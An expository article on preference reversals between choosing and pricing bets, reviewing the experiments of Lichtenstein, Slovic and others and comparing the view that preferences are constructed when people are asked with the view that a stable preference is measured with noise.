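# Preference reversals and the view that preferences are constructed when people are asked

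## Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

A preference reversal occurs when people rank option A above option B if asked one way, but B above A if asked in an equivalent way. Psychologists first set out to produce such reversals around 1970, using simple bets. Economists took up the subject at the end of the 1970s because the pattern conflicts with their standard theory of choice. Much of the debate since then has been about what a preference is, and in particular whether people already have one when asked or construct one in order to answer.

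The usual example uses two bets. One offers a 28/36 chance of winning $10, the other a 3/36 chance of winning $100, and a losing player gets nothing. Their average payoffs are close, at $7.78 and $8.33. A bet with a high chance of a modest prize is called a P-bet (P for probability), and a bet with a low chance of a large prize is called a $-bet. In a choice task, an experimenter shows a person both bets and asks which one they would rather play. In a pricing task, the person sees one bet at a time and names a sum of money for it, typically the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play. Most people choose the P-bet, and most people ask more for the $-bet, so many put the higher price on the bet they turned down, which is called a standard reversal. The opposite pattern, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher, is called a nonstandard reversal and is much rarer.

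The trouble starts when one takes both answers at face value. The price is supposed to be a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is worth exactly as much to the person as the bet. Suppose a woman chooses the P-bet, and then prices the P-bet at $7 and the $-bet at $12. Writing ≻ for "is better than" and ∼ for "is worth the same as", her answers amount to this:

P-bet ≻ $-bet ∼ $12 ≻ $7 ∼ P-bet

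She prefers the P-bet to the $-bet when she chooses between them, but her prices imply the opposite preference. No ranking can contain such a loop. The psychologist Paul Slovic discusses two possible explanations in his 1995 review article, *The Construction of Preference*. Her preferences may be circular, or the price she names for a bet may not be the sum she would treat as equal to it if she had to choose between the two, in which case one of the ∼ signs is false. Both could be true. The second explanation would violate procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same preference order. Economists who describe people as maximising utility need this principle as much as they need preferences not to be circular. If the ranking changes with the elicitation, meaning the procedure for getting a person to express a preference, there is no single quantity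 for the person to maximise.

### Getting people to name an honest price

One possible explanation for the reversals is bargaining habit. Sellers have a reason to ask for more than they would accept, and if participants do the same in the laboratory out of habit, their stated prices are higher than their certainty equivalents. Most of the experiments with real money therefore use a selling procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The participant owns a bet and states the lowest price she would take for it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer equals or exceeds her price, he buys the bet and pays her the offer, not the price she stated. If the offer is lower, she plays the bet.

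Suppose the bet is worth $8 to her. If she asks $10 and the offer is $9, she keeps a bet worth $8 when she could have had $9. If she asks $6 and the offer is $7, she must sell the bet for less than it is worth to her. Unless the offer falls between her asking price and $8, the false price makes no difference. So asking $8 never leaves her worse off than asking any other price, and sometimes leaves her better off.

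The argument for stating an honest price assumes that the participant evaluates the whole procedure, including the random offer, as expected utility theory prescribes. Holt (1986) and Karni and Safra (1987), whom Slovic counts among the economists trying to save utility theory, suggested giving up one of its less central axioms while keeping the assumption that preferences don't run in circles. For a person who violates such an axiom, an honest price may not be the best one to state. Participants may also fail to follow the reasoning, so careful experimenters spend a long time on instructions and practice rounds.

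### From a finding about attention to a prediction

The reversals grew out of earlier work on what people attend to in a bet. In 1968 Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein, of the Oregon Research Institute, published *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking*. They gave people bets such as a .3 chance to win $16 with a .7 chance to lose $4, and collected attractiveness ratings, choices between pairs, and buying or selling prices. Ratings and choices depended mainly on the probabilities, while prices depended mainly on the amount to win when people liked the bet and on the amount to lose when they did not. They proposed that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downward for the chance of not getting it, but only roughly and usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point,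 since people can compare odds with odds and prize with prize.

If that is right, it should be possible to design a pair of bets on which people contradict themselves. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) set out to do this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In one of their pairs, the first bet had a .99 chance to win $4 and a .01 chance to lose $1, and the second had a .33 chance to win $16 and a .67 chance to lose $2. The average payoffs of the two bets differ by a cent.

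In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates made imaginary choices between pairs of bets like this one and, after about an hour of other work, named imaginary selling prices for the same bets one at a time. As predicted, 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the $-bet every time they had chosen the P-bet. Only 17% ever made a nonstandard reversal. The students reported fairly strong preferences even in the choices they later reversed. On a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), the strength of their P-bet choices averaged 3.10 when they went on to reverse and 3.06 when they did not.

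A second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, used buying prices. Reversals became less frequent and less lopsided. People offer less as buyers than they demand as sellers, which removed most of the overpricing of the $-bets. Selling prices for these bets had averaged $3.56 above the expected value, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. Lichtenstein and Slovic concede in a footnote that buying prices are also weaker evidence against utility theory. Paying for a bet reduces its prizes by the price paid, so even a perfect maximiser could reverse if their utility curve had a suitable shape, whereas no curve allows a reversal with selling prices.

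The second experiment is valuable because its bets varied. More students chose the P-bet when the possible loss on the $-bet was larger relative to the P-bet's (a correlation of .82 across the 49 pairs), but the relative size of the losses had no such effect on prices. More students priced the $-bet higher when its prize was larger relative to the P-bet's (.55), but the relative size of the prizes was almost uncorrelated with choices (−.03). These correlations give more direct support than a count of reversals can for the idea that people handle the same information differently when they choose and when they set prices.

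In the third experiment, the researchers tested 14 students individually, played the bets on a roulette wheel, and paid out the winnings. Each student made each choice three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round, and then priced the bets three times in the same way, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Six of the 14 put a higher price on the other bet every time they had chosen the P-bet, and five more did so some of the time.

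Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether simple mistakes could produce the pattern. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P-bet, the same in both tasks, and suppose people report the opposite of their true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The product p(1 − p) can then be calculated from the share of answers in each of the four possible combinations. It cannot exceed .25, but the calculated value did in all three experiments. Even setting p at one half, which gives the largest possible product, fits the data poorly, because standard and nonstandard reversals should then be equally common. In the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers. The test is crude because it assumes that people make mistakes equally often whichever bet they truly prefer, and it does not settle whether more flexible accounts of noise are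 correct.

### The money pump

After the third experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 of the students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed one or more answers after a little persuasion. The experimenter described to the rest a game now known as a money pump. With the prices from the earlier example, the experimenter starts out owning both bets and sells the participant the $-bet for $12, the price she put on it. He then lets her swap it for the P-bet, which she said she would rather play. Finally, he buys the P-bet from her for $7, the price she put on that one. He now has both bets and $5 of her money, although neither bet has been played, and he can repeat the process.

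Three more students changed their answers once they understood the game, but the other two kept refusing to. One student who had noticed the inconsistency said he had used "two different models" for the two tasks and would not change his answers. Another explained that he valued the $-bet differently when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something".

It is unclear whether the nine students who gave way had noticed a mistake about what they had wanted all along or had formed a preference during the interview. The experimenter's comments became more directive the longer a student held out, which put them under some pressure. The money pump was an argument presented to them in the interview. It shows what a person would lose by standing by all three answers and continuing to trade, but not that people do this.

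### The Las Vegas casino

Experiments with students playing for small sums are easy to criticize, so the two psychologists moved theirs to the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in downtown Las Vegas. They described the results in a research bulletin of December 1972, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, and in a journal article the following year. A professional dealer ran the game using a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Anyone could buy 250 chips and play, though a complete game took one to four hours. The 44 people who finished at least one game included seven Las Vegas dealers, a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

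One pair of bets consisted of a P-bet, with an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24, and a $-bet, with a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Each is worth nine chips on average. Slovic reports that players chose the two about equally often but priced the $-bet higher about 88% of the time. Among players who had chosen the P-bet, 87% priced the $-bet higher. This last rate was slightly lower over all ten pairs of favourable bets. The table compares it with rates calculated from the proportions published in 1971.

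| Experiment | Prices and stakes | Standard reversals, when people chose the P-bet | Nonstandard reversals, when people chose the $-bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first | selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second | buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 1971, third | selling, real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | selling, real | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included ten pairs of bets that players could expect to lose on, each bet the mirror image of a favourable one. These pairs test a rival explanation, that gamblers overprice $-bets because they hope to outsmart the dealer or because a high price makes them likelier to get to play. Either motive would lead them to overprice bad bets too. If people instead start from the largest amount on the ticket, which is now a loss, they should price the $-bet too low, and the reversals should run the other way. The results fit this second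 account. Of the 112 times that players chose the unfavourable $-bet, they priced the P-bet higher 85 times (76%), against a 20% rate for the opposite switch. This part of the data is somewhat weaker because the researchers had to set aside 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly cases in which a player had put a positive price on one bad bet and a negative price on the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the source of the bias was cognitive, not motivational. The casino experiment supports that less firmly than its setting suggests. Some players won or lost over $80, but careless pricing cost them very little. Players chose what a chip was worth, nobody went above 25 cents, and 32 of the 53 complete games used 5-cent chips. The random offers ranged only from nine chips below a bet's average payoff to eight chips above it. A player who asked far too much for a good bet never sold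 it, which lost them about two chips compared with ideal pricing, or ten cents in most games.

### The economists try to make it go away

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments that they said were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They wrote that if the reversals were real, perhaps no principle of optimisation lay behind even the simplest choices. They listed 13 objections and possible artefacts, any of which would make the finding irrelevant to economics, and built their design around the list. Slovic describes the main features. They added special incentives to raise motivation, and they controlled for the order of the tasks and for participants' accumulated income. They let people say that they were indifferent, so that a forced choice between equally valued bets would not be counted as a preference. They also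 tested whether people were pricing strategically, as if bargaining. Economists ran the sessions because one objection was that participants behave oddly around psychologists.

The reversals persisted despite all of this. Grether and Plott even observed them more often among participants who had money at stake than among those who did not, although later work on random choice has cast doubt on the measure used in that comparison.

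Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the face value of the prizes and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other, so that a wrong answer reduced a participant's expected winnings. They still found a substantial share of reversals. Reilly (1982) suspected that Grether and Plott's participants had not fully understood the task. He put the money on a desk in front of each person and increased the possible losses. Reversals became somewhat less common but persisted. Reilly acknowledged this but still hoped that stronger incentives and more information would eventually eliminate them. He was partly right, since researchers later eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But by the early 1980s, sloppy experiments were no longer a plausible explanation for the effect, and it was still unclear what it implied about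 the participants.

### Three umpires

Tversky and Thaler (1990) use an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of preferences, in a passage that Slovic places at the head of his review. The first umpire says he calls the pitches as he sees them. He stands for the idea that people have values in the way they have a body temperature, and read them as best they can, with some error. The second says he calls them as they are, and stands for the idea that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On his view, people construct a preference in the course of answering, and Tversky and Thaler thought that the research favoured this view.

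After the experiments above, the hardest of the three positions to defend is that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table, since writing a multiplication differently doesn't change its answer. Researchers still disagree about the other two. Some think people hold a stable preference, an ordering that exists before the question and doesn't depend on how it is asked. They can treat contradictory answers as noisy readings of that ordering. Others think people have a constructed preference, which they put together from cues and strategies that depend on the task. They expect the answer to change with the task even when nobody makes a mistake. A third group thinks people discover what they want through practice. This view is perhaps closest to the umpire who calls them as he sees them, if his eyesight improves over the season.

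The disagreement matters in practice to anyone who has to act on another person's answers, as AI systems increasingly do. A system might ask its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, which of two flights to book or how much a shorter journey is worth, and then act on the reply. If it treats the reply as a report of what the principal already wanted before being asked, it relies on what one can call the readout assumption. A principal who answers as the casino players did would rank the flights one way when asked to choose and another way when asked for a price.

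## The view that preferences are constructed when the question is asked

On the third umpire's view, a woman who picks the P-bet and then asks more for the $-bet had no ranking of the two bets to misreport. She worked out one answer when the experimenter asked her to choose and another, by a different method, when he asked for prices. Slovic writes that people who face decisions like this do not simply read their preferences off some "master list". He draws instead on *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, a 1993 book by John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, which describes people as having a stock of strategies and switching between them to suit the task. Weighing every feature of every option takes much more effort than looking only at the most important feature, so the strategy someone uses depends on what the task makes easy and on how much a good answer matters to them.

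Slovic lists several of these strategies. Someone deciding between two flats might use any of them:

- anchoring and adjustment, which means starting from a number at hand, such as the advertised rent, and moving up or down from it
- relying on the most important attribute, for example by taking the flat with the shorter commute
- eliminating what the options have in common, such as two equally bad kitchens
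- discarding small differences, such as $10 a month in rent
- adding a new attribute that supports one option, such as a nearby park that she notices only once she is leaning towards that flat
- restructuring the problem in some other way until one flat is at least as good as the other in every respect that still counts

These are all sensible ways to decide in reasonable time, but they don't all lead to the same choice of flat. Small changes in a task can also change what people do. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes* (Kim, Seligman and Kable, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which Johnson, Payne and Bettman presented the chances of winning as awkward fractions such as 399/456, which equals 7/8. Reversals became more frequent, although harder arithmetic does not change what a bet is worth.

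Slovic limits the view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, careers, homes, cars, surgical treatments and environments. The view does not imply that a lifelong coffee drinker constructs a preference for coffee over tea every morning. But most of the experiments he reviews concern gambles and environmental improvements, so applying the view to careers and surgery is partly extrapolation.

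The word "constructed" can mean a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that the response format (the form the answer must take) changes how much weight people give each attribute of the options. The strong claim is that people have no ordering of the options until someone asks. Experimenters can test the weak claim directly by changing the format and seeing whether the order changes. The strong claim needs further argument, because a person with a definite ordering might still report it differently in different formats.

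### Answers in the same units as the prize

Scale compatibility is the tendency for people to give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, give two reasons to expect it. When the units differ, people have to translate one into the other, which takes effort and introduces errors, so they may give the attribute less weight. The required answer also draws people's attention to attributes that resemble it.

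They illustrate the second reason with a finding about similarity. People judged East and West Germany to be both more similar and more different than Sri Lanka and Nepal. The two Germanys had many features in common and many that set them apart, at least for people who knew a lot about both. People think of the common features when asked about similarity and of the distinctive ones when asked about difference.

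Slovic and his co-authors first tested the hypothesis on a task that did not involve preferences. They gave 77 Stanford students a list of 12 large American companies, with each company's 1986 market value in billions of dollars and its 1987 rank by profits. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its 1987 rank by market value. Both groups had the same information and were predicting the same thing, so their answers should have put the companies in roughly the same order.

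The two groups ordered the companies differently. Students who answered in dollars gave the 1986 market value in dollars 64% of the combined weight of the two facts, while those who answered in ranks gave it only 32%. When one company in a pair had the higher 1986 market value and the other had the better profit rank, the dollar group put the company with the higher market value ahead 72% of the time, compared with 39% for the rank group. The groups differed even though there was a $75 prize for the most accurate predictions.

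The effect was smaller when 258 people in Oregon predicted students' results in a history course. They saw a letter grade from one earlier course and a class rank from another. The letter grade had a relative weight of .51 for people predicting a grade and .40 for people predicting a rank.

Anchoring could explain all of this, since someone asked to name a dollar amount might start from the dollar amount on the page and adjust it too little. To test this, the researchers asked 78 Stanford undergraduates only to pick which of two students would get the higher grade in history, or which would get the higher rank. The undergraduates did not have to give a number, so they had nothing to adjust. They picked the student with the better letter grade 56% of the time when asked about grades and 49% of the time when asked about ranks. The difference of seven percentage points is modest, but it shows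 that some compatibility effect occurs without anchoring. Slovic and colleagues think anchoring probably adds to the effect when people answer with numbers.

On this hypothesis, people give a bet's prize more weight when they price the bet than when they choose between bets, because a price is in dollars, like the prize, and a choice is not. The extra weight raises the prices of both bets above what choices would imply, but it raises the price of the $-bet much more because its prize is much larger. If the two bets are close in attractiveness, this is enough to reverse their order. Consistent with this account, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in 1990 that overpricing of the $-bet was by far the largest source of the reversals they diagnosed.

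If the shared dollar scale causes reversals, they should become rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic and colleagues gave people six pairs of bets, three with cash prizes and three with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with the others. This is decent evidence for the hypothesis, but over half of the reversals remained, so the shared units are at most part of the explanation.

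The hypothesis also implies that people should reverse their preferences between options that don't involve gambling, as long as one attribute is in dollars. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this with delayed payments. People chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and named the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on the later, larger one 75% of the time. The rate of reversals exceeded 50%, mainly because people overpriced the later payment, as the hypothesis implies. Because the payments didn't depend on chance, these results also count against explaining reversals entirely by the trouble people have with probabilities.

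### The more important attribute

Scale compatibility does not account for one way that choice differs from other tasks. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, people first filled in a missing value to make two options equally attractive, a task called matching. The options were, for example, two baseball players described by batting average and home runs, or two typists described by speed and accuracy. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had made equal. They tended to pick the option that was better on the attribute they cared about more, although their choices should have shown no pattern if they were indifferent.

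Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, turned this into a general hypothesis, the prominence effect, according to which the more important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching. One of their problems concerned road deaths in Israel, about 600 a year at the time. Respondents read about two safety programmes:

| | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year | Chose it |
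|---|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million | 67% |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million | 33% |

Programme X would prevent 70 more casualties a year than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per casualty prevented. Two thirds of the people asked to choose between them preferred X. Other groups saw the same table of costs and casualties with one of the four numbers missing, and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Suppose a respondent whose table had no cost for X wrote $30 million. She would be indifferent between the programmes if X cost $30 million, so at its real cost of $55 million she should favour Y. By this reasoning, only 4% of the people who did this matching task favoured X.

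Scale compatibility can't explain this result. Some of the missing numbers were casualties, and if scale compatibility were the cause, people who filled in those numbers would have given casualties extra weight and leaned towards X. Tversky and his co-authors suggest instead that the two tasks invite different kinds of reasoning. Someone who has to choose can decide that lives matter more than money and stop there, which requires no arithmetic and is easy to defend to oneself and others. But that principle doesn't help people fill in a missing number, because they have to decide how much money a life is worth. Most of them wrote down values that implied a much lower figure than $614,000.

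The prominence effect matters to economists who use surveys to put a monetary value on clean air or wetlands. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, asked people about improvements in air quality and in consumer goods. People tended to choose better air quality when asked which improvement was more valuable to them, but they tended to be willing to pay more for the improvements in consumer goods. In the version Slovic describes, which compared cleaner air with a computer upgrade, 41% of respondents chose the air but put a higher cash value on the upgrade. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, mention similar results with a better camera and a better video recorder.

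Slovic suggests that people can find nobler reasons for choosing clean air than for choosing a faster computer, and that everyone has some idea of what a faster computer costs. This is plausible, but the second point is a reason for the reversals other than prominence. People can use market prices as a guide to a computer's value, but they rarely buy air quality. Some respondents may have answered the pricing question with what the upgrade would cost them instead of what it was worth to them.

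For bets, it's natural to treat the probability of winning as the more important attribute. Prominence then gives the probability extra weight when people choose, while compatibility gives the prize extra weight when they set prices. Both effects make standard reversals more common, so researchers can't tell from the usual experiments with P-bets and $-bets how much each contributes. Removing the dollar prizes helps because it should weaken compatibility but not prominence. Prominence may therefore explain some of the 24% of reversals that remained. However, Kim and her co-authors note that researchers disagree about whether the prominence effect occurs with gambles.

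### The contingent weighting model

Tversky and colleagues expressed the idea of shifting weights in a simple mathematical model. Let P be the probability of winning and X the prize. When people choose, they rank bets by

log P + a log X,

and when they set prices, they rank bets by

log P + b log X.

The numbers a and b are the weights given to the prize relative to the probability. With a weight of 1, the formula is the logarithm of P times X, so it ranks bets by their average payoff. A weight below 1 favours safer bets, and a weight above 1 favours riskier ones. If asking for a price makes the prize count for more, b is greater than a.

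Take the P-bet with a 28/36 chance of $10 and the $-bet with a 3/36 chance of $100. In base-10 logarithms, the P-bet scores −0.109 for its probability and 1 for its prize, while the $-bet scores −1.079 and 2. The P-bet is ahead by 0.970 on probability and behind by 1 on the prize, so the two are tied when the weight on the prize is about 0.970. With a = 0.90 and b = 1.05, the weights fall on either side of this value:

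| Task | Weight on the prize | P-bet | $-bet | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.90 | 0.791 | 0.721 | P-bet |
| Pricing | 1.05 | 0.941 | 1.021 | $-bet |

A small change in one weight is enough to produce a standard reversal. The scores only rank the bets and are not the prices themselves. Kim and her co-authors fitted essentially the same model to 24 people's answers and got average weights of 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices. Someone with those weights would also choose the P-bet in the table and price the $-bet higher.

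The model also implies that the response format matters only for some pairs of bets. Suppose the $-bet's prize varies while everything else stays the same. With the weights in the table, a person chooses the $-bet only if its prize is above about $120, but prices it higher than the P-bet once its prize is above about $84, so she contradicts herself when the prize is between these amounts. Outside that range, her choice and her pricing agree, favouring the P-bet if the prize is $50, for example, and the $-bet if it is $200. Experimenters who want to observe reversals pick pairs whose average payoffs are nearly equal, which are the pairs most likely to fall in the range where the format matters. High reversal rates in such experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often people would contradict themselves over options in ordinary life.

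### Where people look

If people give prizes more weight when they set prices, they may also look at the prizes longer. Schkade and Johnson tested this in 1989 with Mouselab, a program that hides each probability and prize in a box that opens only while the cursor is on it. In one of their experiments, people spent 56% of their time on the prizes when pricing and 51% when choosing. Slovic adds that this share was significantly higher in pricing when people reversed their preferences, but differed little between the tasks when they did not. Since everyone had to type in a dollar amount, that requirement alone is less likely to explain the extra attention.

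Mouselab makes it laborious to look at information, which may change how people do the task. Kim, Seligman and Kable instead used an eye-tracker while 24 people made 100 choices and set 100 prices. When choosing, people looked at a bet's probability slightly more often than at its prize (4.3 against 3.9 times on average). When pricing, they looked more often at the prize (6.7 against 6.1). They also showed strong reversals. For 37% of the pairs with matched payoffs, a person chose the P-bet both times and still priced the $-bet higher. The opposite happened for fewer than 1% of pairs.

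Choosing and pricing differ in more than their units, since only choosing involves comparing two bets. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, therefore compared two ways of evaluating bets before the choice task. Of their 59 students in Cologne, 30 named a minimum selling price for each of 120 bets. The other 29 ranked the same bets in groups of six, which does not require putting a monetary value on them. Students who set prices looked at prizes 1.42 times as often as at probabilities, compared with 0.73 times for students who ranked. The screens for the two tasks looked different, but the result also held when the researchers counted only eye movements within a single prize or probability.

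This is fairly good evidence that asking for a price draws people's eyes to the prizes, but weaker evidence that looking at the prizes raises the prices people give. Kim and colleagues leave open whether people's gaze affects the weights or only reflects them, and suggest making people look equally often at both attributes to find out. They also noticed that people looked at prizes more than probabilities when pricing, although their prices gave the two attributes nearly equal weight.

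Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to measure the relationship between looking and overpricing. They estimated each person's attitude to risk from 32 unrelated choices, used it to calculate certainty equivalents, and subtracted these from the prices people had named. On average, $-bets were overpriced by €4.41 and P-bets by €1.18. Each additional look at the prize of a $-bet was associated with 3.4 cents more overpricing. People looked at these prizes about nine times each, for a total of roughly 30 cents, or 7% of the overpricing. For P-bets, there was no detectable relationship between looking and overpricing. The number of looks may be a poor measure of attention, but nobody could predict the size of a reversal from it.

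### Questions put to memory

Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007, describes how people use memory to construct a value. To decide what something is worth to them, people ask themselves a series of questions, usually without being aware of it, and the task determines which question comes first. The order matters because recalling some things temporarily makes it harder to recall others that compete with them. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has just moved house and has almost remembered her new phone number when a clerk reads out the old one, making her forget the new one.

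A homeowner setting a selling price thinks first of what is good about the house, and this makes its drawbacks harder to recall. A buyer may start with the drawbacks. Both could know the same things about the house and still arrive at different prices. This might help explain why the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's early experiments asked for more as sellers of a bet than they offered as buyers.

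Johnson, Häubl and Keinan tested query theory on the gap between the price owners ask for a mug and the amount of money non-owners would take instead of one. The two groups listed different thoughts about the mug and the money, and these thoughts predicted how much they valued the mug. By changing the order in which people considered the questions, the researchers could remove the gap, or produce a similar one among people who didn't own a mug. This is better causal evidence than the eye-tracking data, because the researchers controlled the order of people's thoughts instead of just recording it. But the results concern the difference between owners and non-owners, and don't explain why the $-bet gains so much more than the P-bet when people set prices. A supporter of query theory could say that being asked for a price makes people think of the prize first, but that would need its own test.

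Weber and Johnson argue that people neither construct preferences from scratch every time nor keep them completely fixed. People have memories of an option before they are asked about it, but how much they recall depends on how the question is asked. Asking can also have lasting effects. In one line of research they review, people who had answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a computer were about a third more likely to buy one over the following months. If this is right, people's answers to a second question may partly result from having been asked the first.

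### What the weights cannot explain

Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way of measuring how compatible an attribute is with an answer. Instead, they compare people's answers in two formats in cases where the compatibility seems obvious, such as when the attribute and the answer are both in dollars. This is enough to test the hypothesis in those cases, but it doesn't help predict what will happen when the units don't make compatibility obvious, such as when someone rates the attractiveness of a job on a scale from 1 to 10.

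The results of the ranking task in Cologne are harder to explain. Taking away the dollar scale should have removed the cause of standard reversals, and these fell from 46.8% of cases among people who set prices to 8.6% among those who ranked. But nonstandard reversals rose from 5.0% to 46.4%, as students who ranked the bets favoured the P-bets even more strongly than they did when choosing. Scale compatibility doesn't explain this difference, because neither ranking nor choosing involves naming a sum of money. Prominence doesn't explain it either. If people weight the more important attribute most heavily when choosing, they should have favoured the safer bet more when choosing than when ranking, but they did the opposite.

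Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found evidence against the idea that only the weights change. In three experiments, people rated the attractiveness of bets and named buying prices for them, and the results were inconsistent with the contingent weighting model. The researchers also rejected expression theory, which holds that people evaluate a bet the same way in every task and change only how they translate that evaluation into an answer. They proposed instead that people use the same two values in both tasks, the appeal of the probability and the appeal of the prize, but add them to rate a bet and multiply them to price it.

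A made-up example shows how this could produce a reversal. Suppose the appeal of each probability is the probability itself, and the appeal of $10 and $100 is 0.07 and 0.7. Adding gives 0.85 for the P-bet and 0.78 for the $-bet, so the P-bet gets the higher rating. Multiplying gives 0.054 and 0.058, so the $-bet gets the higher price. The person values the money and the odds the same way both times. On this theory, she constructs a way of combining these stable values.

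### Whether there was an ordering before the question

The experiments make a strong case for the weak claim, even though researchers disagree about the mechanism. Supporters of the constructive view have often moved quickly to the strong claim. In a report on his research, Tversky described the dependence of choice on the method of elicitation as perhaps the major observation that calls for a constructive approach. But the experiment with the 12 companies shows that a format effect alone can't prove that there was no existing value to report. The students ordered the companies differently when they answered in ranks, even though each company had a market value in 1987 whatever the students thought.

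A defender of the strong claim could reasonably reply that the market value existed independently of the students, while a preference would have to exist in their heads, and that the students may well have constructed their predictions on the spot. Researchers can check a prediction against the stock market, but they have no such record of how much a person wanted the P-bet. This makes the strong claim hard to refute, but also hard to support. The same pattern of choices and prices could appear whether people have a definite preference that both formats distort or have no preference until they answer.

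One can therefore accept every format effect and still regard it as a problem of measurement. In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) does this for judgments about health care and the environment, describing current methods as biased measures of people's values. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume something similar when they calculate overpricing, since they treat a certainty equivalent estimated from choices as correct. But one needs a reason to trust choices more than prices. Slovic cautions that calling a bet overpriced means only that its price is too high compared with people's choices, not that the choices reveal what they truly prefer.

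The strong claim is also implausible if it applies to every pair of options. In the example with varying prizes, the person favours the P-bet in both tasks when the $-bet pays $50, and the $-bet in both when it pays $200. It would be odd to deny that she has a preference when her answers agree in this way. The mathematical psychologist David Krantz suggested a more moderate version, which Slovic quotes with apparent sympathy. People have many goals that they can't convert into a single currency, so their ordering may be partial, and for some pairs of options there may be nothing to maximise. Such a person could firmly prefer some bets to others and have no preference between two that are good in different ways. The format would then decide the answer only for the second kind of pair. This fits the evidence better than the claim that no ordering exists, but so does a complete ordering that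 each format distorts a little.

In the usual model of shared medical decisions, the doctor supplies the facts and the patient, who knows what she wants, makes the choice. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argues that this can't be the justification for sharing decisions if the strong claim is true, because the patient then forms her preference while the doctor explains the options and asks the question. The doctor is helping to create that preference and has to do so deliberately and without dominating the patient, which makes the job harder. If only the weak claim is true, the doctor has the more familiar task of trying to work out what the patient wanted all along, and could do this by asking the question in several ways and noticing where the answers disagree.

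## The view that a stable preference is measured with noise

Many economists treat each choice between bets as an imperfect reading of a stable preference. They point out that people contradict themselves even when the question stays the same. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, looked at choices between gambles in which people saw some pairs twice in a row. The second choice differed from the first in 16% of cases for the pairs that were easiest to compare, and in nearly 30% for the hardest. Few of these people can have changed their attitude to money and risk between the two choices. More likely, they misread a number or found the two gambles about equally good.

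If one procedure gives such variable answers, two procedures can disagree even when the person's preference stays the same. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, add that there is no reason to expect two procedures to be equally noisy. Similarly, an accurate thermometer and a less accurate one will often give different readings for the same patient, although she has only one temperature. This view corresponds to that of the umpire who calls the pitches as he sees them.

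### One value and two errors

In the model of O'Donoghue and colleagues, each person has one indifference value for a bet, v, which is the sure sum she would truly find exactly as good. When she names a price, she reports v plus a random error. When she chooses between the bet and a sure sum s, she acts as if the bet were worth v plus a different random error, and takes the sure sum if it is larger. Both errors average zero, but one can vary more than the other. Let F be the probability that an error is no larger than a given amount, with one F for choice and another for pricing. Then:

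chance of taking the sure sum = F_choice(s − v)

chance of pricing the bet below the sure sum = F_pricing(s − v)

A stable preference means that v is the same in both lines.

Suppose the bet is worth $9 to a woman and the sure offer is $10. Her errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1 when she chooses and $4 when she sets a price. The offer beats the bet by one standard deviation in the first case and by only a quarter of one in the second, so she picks the safe option 84% of the time by choice and 60% of the time by price. If the two errors are independent, her answers combine like this:

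| | Prices the bet below $10 | Prices the bet above $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure $10 | 50% | 34% (standard reversal) |
| Plays the bet | 10% (nonstandard reversal) | 6% |

The sure $10 is the safer option, so it takes the place of the P-bet here. Standard reversals outnumber nonstandard ones by more than three to one, even though she has a single preference and neither procedure is biased. An excess of standard reversals therefore does not rule out a stable preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic's early test for simple mistakes assumed a fixed error rate for each task. In this model, the error rate more realistically falls as the gap between the options grows.

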